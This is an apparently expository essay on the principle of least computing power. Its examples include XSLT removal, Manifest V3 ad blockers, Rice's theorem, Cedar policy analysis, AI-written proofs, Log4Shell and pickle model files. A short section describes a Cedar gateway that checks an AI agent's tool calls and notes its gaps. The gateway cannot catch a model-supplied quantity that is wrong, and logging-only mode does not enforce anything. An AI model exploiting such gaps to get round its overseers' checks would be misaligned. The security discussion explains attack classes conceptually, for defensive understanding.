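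JSON succeeded without the shared definitions Berners-Lee had hoped for. RDF identifies each property with a web address, so that programs written by strangers can agree on what "noon temperature" means. In the JSON example, "noon" is only a label. The farmer has to check the weather office's documentation to learn that it refers to temperature and whether the unit is Celsius. That usually takes a programmer a few minutes, and apparently most people were willing to do it. JSON supports the part of his argument about leaving out computation.

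### Why browser makers are removing XSLT

XSLT (Extensible Stylesheet Language Transformations) is a language for converting XML documents into other forms, such as web pages. A publisher can put data in an XML file and add a line that points to an XSLT stylesheet. Someone who opens the file in a browser sees a readable table, and other programs can ignore the stylesheet and read the XML. This fits the rule of least power rather well, because the data stays in XML, which computes nothing.

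Browser makers have nevertheless decided to remove XSLT. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) gives Chrome's reasons. Browsers had stayed with the first version of XSLT, from 1999, while JavaScript replaced it for most uses. Chrome ran XSLT with libxslt, an old library written in C, where memory errors can let attackers run their own code. Nobody maintained libxslt for about six months of 2025, and attackers had recently exploited flaws in XSLT software.

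Few pages use XSLT. Freed estimated that the stylesheet line appears in about 0.001% of page loads, which is roughly the level at which Chrome normally considers a feature safe to remove. Scripts that call the browser's XSLT functions appeared in about 0.05% of page loads, fifty times that level, but Freed judged that the risk XSLT posed to every Chrome user outweighed the breakage from removing it.

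The developers of the Firefox and Safari engines also supported removing XSLT. Eric Meyer, a longtime writer on web standards, argued in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) that no browser maker was keen to keep it. Taylor (2026) reported in *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn't Broken* that Chrome 158 switched XSLT off in November 2026. Sites and companies that opt out can keep it until August 2027. Microsoft plans to disable it in Edge in December 2026, according to WindowsForum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026).

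Many web developers objected. In *Removing XSLT from the browser*, a post on the blog of the XSLT software company Saxonica, Tovey-Walsh (2025) expected the change to break thousands of the company's pages and perhaps tens of thousands of others. He also saw it as a step towards a browser monoculture. In the discussion of Freed's proposal, the owner of a small website asked how to make a news feed readable to visitors without XSLT. Chris Harrelson, who had approved the plan, suggested adding a *polyfill*, a script that replaces the missing feature. The owner asked why the browser couldn't load that script by itself, and Harrelson answered that this was much harder than it might seem.

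Freed estimates that about 75% of the sites that use XSLT show no visible damage without it, and that the polyfill repairs 82% of the rest. That leaves about 4.5% of the sites that use XSLT (25% × 18%) broken even if their owners add the polyfill.

The reuse argument covers publishers choosing a language but leaves out the people who maintain an interpreter for every language publishers might choose. Browser makers must maintain a JavaScript engine anyway, so a publisher's use of XSLT saves them no work and gives them a second, neglected engine to keep secure. The danger Freed described came from the engine's old C code, not from anything an XSLT stylesheet can compute. Someone could have rewritten the engine in a safer language, but Freed said the Chrome team had no plan to bring XSLT back even if that happened.

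Publishers who add the polyfill now depend on a more powerful language, but their data is as usable as before. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), an article written by AI, describes a check of New Zealand websites' sitemaps, the XML files that list a site's pages for search engines. Of the 36 sitemaps Newswire could read, nine relied on XSLT and now appear in Chrome as raw code, but search engines still read the same XML.

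### Ad blockers and Chrome's declarative rules

An ad blocker is a browser extension that stops pages from loading advertisements and *trackers*, which record what people do across sites. Under Chrome's older extension system, Manifest V2, ad blockers used an interface called webRequest. Whenever a page tried to load something, such as an image or a script, Chrome held the request and passed its details to the extension. The extension could then run any JavaScript to determine whether Chrome should allow the request.

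Manifest V3, which Google announced in 2018, replaces this with declarativeNetRequest. Ad blockers now supply data instead of a program. The extension gives Chrome a list of rules in JSON, such as "block scripts from ads.example", and Chrome compares each request with the list.

Google gave privacy, security and speed as its reasons. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that Google pointed to extensions that had stolen users' data, inserted advertisements into pages or used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Chrome can also apply a fixed list of rules without waiting for an extension's code.

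The speed argument is the weakest of these. The developers of the ad blocker Ghostery found that the several ad blockers they tested delayed requests by less than a millisecond, as ZDNet reported in *Google backtracks on Chrome modifications that would have crippled ad blockers*. The Chrome team softened its plans within hours of that study.

The privacy argument is better, but it applies only to extensions that no longer need permission to watch requests and read pages. An ad blocker that only supplies rules can work without seeing which pages its user visits, whereas with webRequest it had to see them all. Manifest V3 still lets an extension watch requests and read pages if the user gives it permission, so a malicious extension can go on copying someone's browsing history.

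Ad-blocker developers objected that they need more than a fixed list, because advertisers keep changing their methods to get past it. Google initially guaranteed each extension room for 30,000 rules, less than half the number in EasyList, which many ad blockers start from. Google later relaxed the limits. Manifest V3 also shuts down an extension's own code after 30 seconds without activity, and developers worried that ads would get through while the code restarted.

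Some filters have no equivalent in the new rules. A Privacy Guides forum thread about *Privacy vs. Profit* lists examples from uBlock Origin Lite, the Manifest V3 version of the blocker uBlock Origin. One is a filter that covers a site under every domain ending, such as example.com and example.de. According to the thread, filter lists also update only when the whole extension does, so a new kind of advertisement may get through for longer.

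In 2025, Lukic and Papadopoulos measured the effect using four ad blockers that existed in both versions. They loaded 924 popular, ad-supported websites five times with each one, and counted what it removed by comparing the results with those from a browser without a blocker.

| Average for the four blockers | Manifest V2 | Manifest V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements blocked per site | 1.46 | 1.42 |
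| Trackers blocked per site | 14.49 | 16.27 |
| Compared screenshots with empty boxes left behind | 0% | 21–22% |

The difference in advertisements was not statistically significant. The difference in trackers was, but it came entirely from two of the blockers, Adblock Plus and Stands. The weaker interface is unlikely to have caused it, since a Manifest V2 extension could have applied the same rules. Each product probably used different lists in its two versions. AdGuard and uBlock Origin blocked about as much under either system. Smaller samples of less popular sites gave similar results, and the four Manifest V3 blockers did not interfere with one another when run together.

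These results count against the prediction that Manifest V3 would cripple ad blockers. They are weaker evidence on the developers' worry that advertisers will adapt. The experiment compared averages over ordinary visits, in which the blockers removed fewer than two advertisements per site, so a serious failure on a few difficult sites would hardly show. It also didn't measure how long each version takes to catch up when a site finds a new way around the filters, which is where running code should help most.

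The rule of least power is hard to apply here because it recommends the least powerful language *suitable* for the purpose, and the parties disagree about the purpose. Declarative rules appear to be enough to block the advertisements that most people meet on most sites, but nobody has shown that they are enough to keep up with opponents who study them. The weather office could choose its own language and accept the consequences, whereas Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, made the choice for ad-blocker developers. Mozilla has said that Firefox will continue to support both systems, so users who need a filter that the declarative rules can't express can switch browsers.

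## Analysis: what can be known about a program before it runs

When an ad blocker gives Chrome a list of declarative rules, Chrome can work out what the rules will block before the user opens a page. An extension that makes the same decisions in JavaScript is harder to judge in advance. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn claim that programs in weaker languages are easier to predict. Part of this claim is a mathematical theorem, but whether the rest holds depends on which programs people write and what they want to know about them.

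### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will ever finish. No method can solve it for every program in a Turing-complete language, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. Running a program gives the answer only if it finishes, since a program that is still running after a year might finish the next day.

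To see why no method works, suppose someone has written a checker that always gives the right answer. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

1. It uses the checker to find out whether that program finishes when its input is its own text.
2. If the checker's answer is "finishes", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
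3. If the answer is "never finishes", Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if the checker returns "finishes" and stops if the checker returns "never finishes". The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. The argument fails for Turner's language, in which every program ends, because nobody can write the endless loop in step 2.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. *Rice's theorem* implies that no method can answer any question about what programs do, for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The shop might want to know whether a script will ever show a negative price. Suppose a tool could answer this for every script. Take any program P with any input, and write a script that first runs P with its display switched off and then shows a price of −$1. The script shows a negative price if P finishes, and otherwise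 it never does. The tool's answer would therefore reveal whether P finishes, which no tool can do in every case. The same construction works for any behaviour that some programs have and a program that does nothing lacks. (If the program that does nothing has the behaviour, ask about its absence instead.)

The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "eval". It also doesn't cover questions with a time limit. Running a script for a million steps shows whether it finishes within that limit.

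Both results are about computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, so if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it is in a loop and will never finish. But even a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so nobody can rely on waiting for a repeat.

### Which questions weaker languages make answerable

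A question is *decidable* if some method answers it correctly in every case and always finishes. The table covers three questions someone might ask about a rule, pattern or program before using it.

| Language | Does it always finish? | Can it ever match, or produce a result? | Do two of them always agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Yes | Decidable | Decidable |
| Context-free grammars | Yes | Decidable | Undecidable |
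| Datalog, without "not" | Yes | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Any Turing-complete language | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For regular expressions and grammars, "finish" means finish checking one text. (Many programming languages add features to regular expressions that take them beyond the textbook kind.)

Regular expressions are easy to analyze because each one corresponds to a machine with a fixed number of states. To find out whether an expression can match anything, a tool follows the machine's possible moves from the start and checks whether any lead to a state that accepts the text. To compare two expressions, it tracks which pairs of states their machines can reach when reading the same text. If one machine has 10 states and the other 20, there are at most 200 pairs to examine. The expressions differ only if the tool can reach a pair in which one machine accepts and the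 other doesn't.

Context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets, are too expressive for any method to always tell whether two of them allow the same texts. For any program, there is a grammar that allows every text except a complete record of the program's run. If the program never finishes, no such record exists, and the grammar allows every text. So a method that could tell whether this grammar allows the same texts as one that allows everything would also solve the halting problem.

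Datalog is a language of rules that derive new facts from known ones. A programmer might write that town X is reachable from town Y if a road leads from Y to X, or if a road leads from Y to a third town from which X is reachable. Datalog programs always finish, because the rules can only combine existing names. With 10 towns, there are at most 100 facts of the form "X is reachable from Y". But no method can tell in every case whether two sets of Datalog rules always derive the same facts.

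Even when every program in a language is guaranteed to end, no method can always tell whether two of them give the same outputs. In the language with only fixed-length loops that matklad described, a programmer can write a program that takes a number *n*, imitates any program P from a general-purpose language for *n* steps, and outputs "yes" if P has finished by then and "no" if it hasn't. This program always finishes. It gives the same outputs as a program that always outputs "no" exactly when P never finishes, so comparing the two would require solving the halting problem.

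A decidable question can still take too much time or memory to answer. Consider a regular expression for texts of 0s and 1s in which the *n*th symbol from the end is a 1. A machine that reads the text once, one symbol at a time, has to keep track of the last *n* symbols, because the text could end at any point. That takes 2^*n* states, about a million for *n* = 20 and about a million billion for *n* = 50. The problem is worse if the notation also has an abbreviation for "this pattern, twice in a row". Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1972, without relying on any unproved assumption, that every method of comparing such expressions needs memory that grows exponentially in the worst case.

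### Listing what a task needs without running it

Programmers face this choice in practice in *build systems*, tools that turn a project's source files into finished ones. After a file changes, a good build system repeats only the affected tasks, so it has to determine each task's *dependencies*, the files or values the task uses. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) describe such tools mathematically in an expanded version of their paper *Build Systems à la Carte* (2018). Their examples include Make and the spreadsheet program Excel, which recalculates the cells that depend on a changed cell.

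In this description, a task requests each thing it needs by name, using a function it is given (here called "fetch"), instead of opening files itself. In the weaker kind of task, called *applicative*, the contents of one file can't affect which files the task requests. In the stronger kind, called *monadic*, the contents of one file can determine what the task requests next.

Suppose the shop builds its web page from prices.txt and layout.txt. A tool can discover this by giving the task a fake fetch, which records each requested name and returns nothing. An applicative task makes the same requests whatever the files contain, so the tool gets the complete list without opening either file. Now suppose the task first reads catalogue.txt, which names a separate file for each product, and then fetches those files. The fake fetch records only catalogue.txt because the other names are inside that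 file, so the tool has to start running the task to find them.

An Excel formula such as =A1+A2 names the cells it depends on. Excel also allows =INDIRECT("A"&C1), which reads cell A1 if C1 contains 1 and cell A500 if C1 contains 500, so its dependencies can change whenever C1 does.

Because an applicative system has the list of dependencies in advance, it can treat them as an unordered set and prepare them in parallel, as a co-author of the paper notes in a post republished by Hacklines. A monadic system may have to finish one dependency before the name of the next is available.

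An intermediate kind of task, called *selective*, can choose between alternatives but has to declare all of them. If the shop uses sale.txt during a sale and prices.txt otherwise, a tool can list everything the task might need (the sale setting and both files) and everything it will certainly need (only the setting). Debian's *Build.hs*, a file of Haskell code, has a function for each list. In one of its examples, the longer list shows tasks depending on each other in a circle that never occurs when they run, so a tool that refused every apparent circle would reject a working script.

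People who start with the weaker interface tend to find ways around it. Mitchell (2014), in *applicative vs monadic build systems*, noted that a Makefile can run a command and insert its output before Make works out the dependencies, or include extra rules that the build itself has produced. Every applicative system he looked at seemed to have such a mechanism, and he thought an openly monadic design was a clearer foundation. Static lists still have their advantage, but his observation suggests that builds of any size need some dynamic dependencies, and a tool that supports them through a workaround may be harder to analyse than one designed for them.

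### Comparing two Cedar policies

Cedar is Amazon's language for *authorization*, which means deciding who may do what. An application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which checks it against a set of policies. This one, adapted from an example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, allows a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they are limited editions:

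```
permit (principal, action == Action::"BulkDiscount", resource)
when   { context.quantity >= 50 }
unless { context.limitedEdition };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a policy that begins with "forbid" overrides every "permit".

Suppose someone changes the last line to `unless { context.limitedEdition && context.quantity > 200 };`. The new line has an extra condition, so it may look stricter. To check, a tool can translate both versions into logic, writing *q* for the quantity and *L* for "the item is a limited edition":

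- Old policy: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*
- New policy: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

It then gives both formulas to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Here the solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other refuses, and it finds an order for 73 limited-edition items. The change allows the discount on every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items. If the solver had found no such request, it would have proved that the two versions agree on every possible order.

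Cedar has no general loops, and its policies can't change any data, but these limits alone would not make the comparison decidable. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that groups of users can belong to larger groups, but never in a circle. A solver that doesn't know this might report a difference that arises only if teams A and B belong to each other. Stating the rule for every team would make the problem undecidable, and the solver may never answer. Because a policy can refer to only a limited number of users and groups, Cutler and colleagues state the rule for just those. Their translation also requires each policy to pass a type checker first. Rego, a popular rival, builds on Datalog and can express more, but Cutler and colleagues argue that an analyser for it would be difficult to build because the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable.

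Cedar's developers tested the analysis on policies for three example applications. In each, they replaced a policy that covers a list of actions with a separate policy for each action. The two versions are equivalent only if none of the listed actions has further actions grouped under it, so the developers ran the comparison once with correct versions and once with an extra action that broke the equivalence. Translation and solving together took between 45 and 134 milliseconds. They proved on paper that the analysis always gives the right answer for policies that pass the type checker, though a computer-checked version of the proof was still in progress in 2024. The proof covers a mathematical model of Cedar, so they also run the model and the real engine on random inputs to check that the two behave the same way. This testing had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by then.

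Cedar's median decision time was also 29 to 35 times shorter than that of OpenFGA, another authorization system, and 43 to 81 times shorter than Rego's. As one application grew from 5 to 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, Cedar's median rose from 4 to 5 microseconds and Rego's from 76 to 676. These results probably have more to do with how well Cedar suits this job than with its lack of loops. All three applications depend on groups within groups, which Cedar handles directly and Rego's users have to program themselves. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, and OpenFGA's developers told them that the in-memory version they tested is mainly for debugging.

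### Cedar as a gate for AI agents

Amazon now uses Cedar to control what AI agents do. A feature of its AgentCore service places a gateway between an agent and its tools. The feature has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway checks every tool call against the Cedar policies before passing it on, and blocks any call that no policy permits. The list of tools it gives the agent omits any that the policies would always refuse.

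In the discount example, the customer's status can come from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model's own tool call. Cedar will reliably refuse a discount on an order of 5 items, but it cannot detect the error if the model writes 50 instead. The gateway also checks only the calls that go through it, and administrators can set it to record decisions without enforcing them.

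Administrators can describe a policy in English and have a language model write it in Cedar. AgentCore checks the result against descriptions of the tools to catch references to tools or inputs that don't exist. It then runs the solver to find policies that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions, such as requiring a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum. This would be hard if the policies were written in Python, because an automatic process that rejects bad policies needs a definite answer each time, and a solver can't guarantee one for arbitrary Python code.

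### The same argument about stored knowledge

AI researchers had a similar debate in the 1980s about *knowledge representation* systems, which store definitions and facts and draw conclusions from them. One of their main tasks was *classification*, or finding where a new concept belongs among existing ones. For example, if someone asks for the area of a three-sided polygon, the system should recognise it as a triangle and use the formula it already has.

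*The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) reported that the time needed to compare definitions was "perilously sensitive to small changes" in the language used to write them. A program can compare definitions quickly in a very small language that can express "a person all of whose children are doctors". If the language also allows people to narrow a relation, say from "child" to "child who is a lawyer", no known method is fast in every case. *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) argued that this trade-off between expressiveness and tractable reasoning explained the differences among several existing systems.

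They recommended that a general-purpose system leave out any construct that could make correct classification unacceptably slow. According to *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (Doyle and Patil, 1991), they reasoned that people might use the system for life-or-death decisions. Neither a good average speed nor faster computers would guarantee an acceptable worst case, and a system that sometimes gave wrong answers or missed some would be undependable.

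Doyle and Patil had worked with NIKL, one of these restricted systems, and thought the recommendation defeated its own purpose. They listed everyday concepts that such languages could not define:

- a person who may legally work in the US, because the definition needs "or" (a citizen or a legal immigrant)
- an unemployed person, because it needs "not"
- a person at risk of infection, because it refers to itself (someone in contact with a person who is infected or at risk)
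- the eldest member of a group, because it compares members with one another.

A user who needs such a concept can enter it without a definition, but then the system can't recognise examples of it. The user can instead write their own code outside the system, which brings back the slow reasoning that the restriction was meant to prevent. NIKL also let users declare that two concepts were opposites, but its classifier didn't use the declaration. If a user defined "unhappy" as the emotional state opposite to "happy", NIKL classified "unhappy" as equivalent to "emotional state" and merged the two.

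Doyle and Patil also rejected speed as the standard. "Fast enough for the most critical applications" isn't a definite requirement, because someone can always think of an emergency that needs a faster system. A language could permit a construct that takes a lot of computation and leave users to apply it sparingly. They preferred a fully expressive language with a classifier that sometimes fails to find an answer, and proposed judging systems by how useful their answers are relative to the time and other resources they take.

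Doyle and Patil's examples are convincing against restricted languages meant to serve every purpose, but less so against a language with one narrow job. Cedar, for instance, doesn't need to define the eldest member of a group. Its "or" and "not" let it express the rule about legal employment in one line, but they also make comparing policies hard in the worst case. By Levesque and Brachman's standard of guaranteed speed, Cedar is already too expressive, yet solvers handle its example policies in about a tenth of a second. That supports Doyle and Patil's view that worst-case running time is a poor measure of usefulness. But Cedar's designers still excluded features that would have made the comparison undecidable, which is closer to Levesque and Brachman's advice.

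Later researchers developed both expressive and lightweight languages for defining concepts. OWL, the web's standard language for this, has an expressive version and a lightweight one that guarantees fast classification. Biomedical researchers use the logic behind the lightweight version for large collections of medical terms.

### Undecidable questions about ordinary programs

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that answers correctly for every program, but it allows one that answers correctly for most programs and reports "don't know" for the rest. Programmers rarely write anything like Contrary. Any competent programmer can tell that a loop that displays each item in a price list once will finish, and a fairly simple tool can determine this too.

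Software companies rely on such incomplete tools. Type checkers, for example, reject any program in which they can't rule out certain mistakes, such as multiplying a price by a customer's name. They also reject some harmless programs, and the programmer usually rewrites a few lines to satisfy the checker. Other tools accept nearly everything and warn about suspicious code, but may miss some bugs.

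So the theorem alone is a weak reason to avoid a powerful language. The better reason is that some systems have no good way to handle a result of "don't know". A programmer checking their own code can simplify it or look for the answer themselves, but a system that accepts policies from thousands of customers, or scripts from strangers, has to reject the program or take a risk. An attacker can also deliberately write code that the tool can't analyse. A language like Cedar avoids the problem because its analysis always gives an answer, at least if the solver has enough time.

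People can also supply proofs that an automatic tool can't find. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has some property, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. No method can find such a proof for every program that has the property, but checking a finished proof is routine. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a compiler for the C language, among the early successes. The obstacle was the effort of writing the proofs. CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that this effort still kept verified code rare in production.

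### When AI writes the proofs

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. He expected AI to make verification mainstream.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software converted the existing fuzz tests into precise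 statements, and Claude then had to prove that the program doesn't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports roughly 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML. XML can't compute anything, but the bug still let certain documents make the library write outside the memory reserved for them.

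Claude could establish something important about existing libraries whose programmers had not limited themselves to constructs that are easy to analyse. This considerably weakens the argument for weak languages. Someone who owns a program and can pay for a proof now has less reason to give up a powerful language just to have the program analysed.

The two kinds of guarantee still differ in scope. Each of Claude's proofs covers one version of one program, and after a change somebody has to repair the proof or write a new one. The guarantee that Cedar policies finish and that a solver can compare them also covers future policies, including those written to be hard to understand. If Claude fails to prove that a stranger's program is safe, the program may be dangerous, or the proof may be hard to find.

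The property that Claude proved is also modest, because a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies to 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Every such proof depends on its model of the computer. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers everything a Linux program does on the x86 processors common in ordinary computers. Like Anthropic's, it deals with the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The same method works for code from many languages, so the choice of source language matters less here than the rule of least power suggests. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes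 the approach but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem. He argues that the proofs need no human review, but that people must still check the definitions and the models of the processor and of Linux, because a mistake in any of these can invalidate the result.

Someone also has to state what the program should do. "Never crashes" is easy to state because it means the same for every program, but "gives the discount to the right customers" means something different in every shop. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think the bottleneck has moved to writing such statements and choosing the right assumptions, now that proofs are easier to produce (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). If so, a small language will still have an advantage as provers improve, because a person can check its programs more easily. Suppose an administrator asks AgentCore for a refund limit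 of $500 and the model writes $5,000. The policy passes every automatic check because a $5,000 limit is not illogical, so a person has to notice the extra zero, which is much easier in a three-line policy than in a long program.

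## Security: fewer things an attacker can make a program do

Software on the internet has to read text from attackers, and a more powerful input language lets them make the software do more. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn wrote only three sentences about security in 2006, but five years later a group of security researchers developed the idea into a theory.

### Input as a program

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) starts from the idea that anyone who sends a message to a computer is asking it to compute something. If a customer types a search into the shop's website, the text determines which parts of the server's code run, and on what values. In that sense the input is a program, and the code that reads it is an interpreter. An attack is an input that produces a computation the programmer didn't expect. The attacker is programming what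 security researchers call a *weird machine*, which consists of all the states the software can get into, including the ones nobody planned.

In *SQL injection*, for example, a website builds a database query by pasting a customer's text into a line of SQL. If the text contains the right punctuation, the database treats the rest of it as more SQL, so a customer who was meant to supply only a word can write code that the database runs.

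Dejector, a tool from 2005, prevents this by shrinking the language. It keeps only the rules of SQL's grammar that produce the queries the website is supposed to send, and rejects any query that doesn't fit them. Customers can still change the word they are searching for, but not the structure of the query. Several rival tools described the permitted queries with finite-state machines, which are too weak to handle SQL's nested brackets.

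Sassaman and colleagues' general advice is to define exactly which inputs are valid, in the weakest language that will do. A *parser*, the code that works out the structure of a text, should then check the entire input before any other code acts on it. They and others call this approach *language-theoretic security*, and their slogan is "Starve the Turing beast". They cite the W3C rule of least power and connect it to the principle of least privilege, arguing that computing power is a privilege, which designers should grant as sparingly as access to files.

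Berners-Lee later added a note to his 1998 page crediting Meredith Patterson with pointing out that the principle matters for the security of interfaces exposed to attack. He cites *The Science of Insecurity*, a talk that Patterson and Sergey Bratus gave in 2011 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference.

The theory also requires that any two programs that read the same message interpret it the same way. Sassaman and colleagues found programs that interpreted the certificates that prove a website's identity differently. An attacker could request a certificate for a name made up of a well-known site's address, a special character, and the attacker's own domain. The issuing authority read the whole name and approved it because the attacker owned the domain at the end. Some browsers treated the special character as the end of the name and accepted the certificate as the well-known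 site's.

A tool can always check whether two parsers accept the same inputs if the languages are deterministic context-free, meaning a machine with one stack can read them without guessing, but not for context-free languages in general. Sassaman and colleagues therefore also criticise the internet maxim that programs should be liberal in what they accept, because lenient programs interpret malformed input in different ways. Berners-Lee recommends a version of that maxim on the same page as the rule of least power.

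Some of their claims are too strong. They write that a system whose inputs "cannot be simply parsed cannot in practice be made secure", and that this is hopeless for Turing-complete languages because nobody can decide which inputs are valid. But browsers routinely decide whether a text is a correctly formed JavaScript program, even though they can't always decide what the program will do. A parser can fully check the form of a program in a powerful language, but this gives little protection, because a malicious script is as well formed as any other. The same check protects more in a weak language, because a well-formed program can do much less harm.

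The theoretical ranking of languages is also a poor guide to how hard a check is. Sassaman and colleagues prove that PKCS#1, a format for digital signatures, is beyond context-free because its padding must fill exactly the space the other parts leave, yet a short program can check it. In 2006 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to forge signatures that some software accepted because it did not check the padding properly. His attack supports the advice to check the whole input more than the advice to weaken the language.

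### Log4Shell

A *log* is a record of what a program has done, such as "customer searched for desk lamp", which its operators can read when something goes wrong. Log4j is a free library, maintained by volunteers, that writes logs for Java programs. Thousands of other software packages contain it.

A log message only needs to be text. But Log4j, a Java logging library, searched messages for a special notation and replaced it with the result of a lookup, such as the version of Java in use. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, traces the vulnerability to July 2013, when a user asked for lookups through JNDI, a Java service that finds things by name, and supplied the code. The Log4j team accepted it on 18 July.

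JNDI could contact another computer and load code from it. Anyone who could get text into a program's log could therefore make that program run code of their choice. On many websites, typing into a form was enough. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw, later known as Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours responding, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The Board found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, although it could find no authoritative figures.

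Log4j's lookup notation could hardly compute anything, but it was dangerous because a lookup had the authority to contact other computers and bring back code. A designer who worried only about Turing-completeness would have missed this danger. The Log4j team could have protected every server by treating messages as plain text. Least privilege would also have helped, because a server that can't connect to unknown computers can't download an attacker's code from them, but the operators of each server would have had to set that up.

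The repairs to Log4j are some evidence for removing power instead of supervising it. Version 2.15.0 stopped processing lookups in messages by default and restricted how Log4j used JNDI. Within days, researchers found another way to make Log4j run an attacker's code. Version 2.16.0 removed message lookups completely and disabled JNDI unless an operator turns it on. The Apache Log4j team described the removal as extra hardening that the original flaw did not require, but the Board lists this version as the fix for the later flaw. Lookups still worked in configuration files, where one could refer to itself and loop until the program crashed. Version 2.17.0 fixed this problem, which XML's designers had avoided by forbidding entities to refer to themselves.

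Kay's argument that designers should leave room for future requirements looks weaker here than it did for data formats. One user wanted the JNDI lookup, but every program that contained Log4j received it, even if the program's developers had never heard of the feature.

### Pickle and safetensors

An AI model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers that training has adjusted. To share a model, people save its weights in a file, and for years they usually used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

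A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and a small stack machine runs each one once, in order. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so in computing power alone it is one of the weakest interpreters in common use. But *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes instructions that import any function from the user's Python installation and others that call it. As with Log4j's lookups, the danger comes from pickle's authority, because a malicious file can use these instructions to do whatever the person loading the file could do, such as deleting or copying files.

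Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, created Safetensors, a format that contains no instructions. According to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a JSON header of at most 100 megabytes, followed by the raw numbers. The header lists each block of weights with its type, dimensions and position in the file. For example, if the header describes a block of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each, starting at byte 0 and ending at byte 4,000,000, the software can check that 1,000 × 1,000 × 4 = 4,000,000 before it reads any of the numbers. This is very close to what Sassaman and colleagues recommend.

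The weaker format is also faster. Its header gives the position of every block, so a program can read one block without the rest of the file, or use the numbers directly from the disk without first copying them. The format can't save arbitrary Python objects, but someone who only wants the weights doesn't need them. Publishers of models with unusual designs sometimes have to supply Python code as well, and users who run it are again at risk of running malicious code.

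Safetensors is now the default on Hugging Face, but pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing, and that publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of these repositories, and the most popular one had 7.2 million downloads a month.

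Few of the popular files seem to be malicious. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of the 9,544 pickle files, and it labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues appear to count all 21 as false alarms. This doesn't show that pickle files in general are safe. Malicious ones do turn up on Hugging Face, and a sample of popular repositories would probably miss a file that an attacker uploaded last week or sent to one victim.

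The 2,998 "caution" labels illustrate a drawback of keeping the powerful format and inspecting each file. One defence is to load pickle files but allow only functions on an approved list. PickleBall, the loader introduced in the 2025 study, works this way, and it refused 51 of 252 harmless models in the study's own evaluation. Another defence is to scan each file before loading it. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

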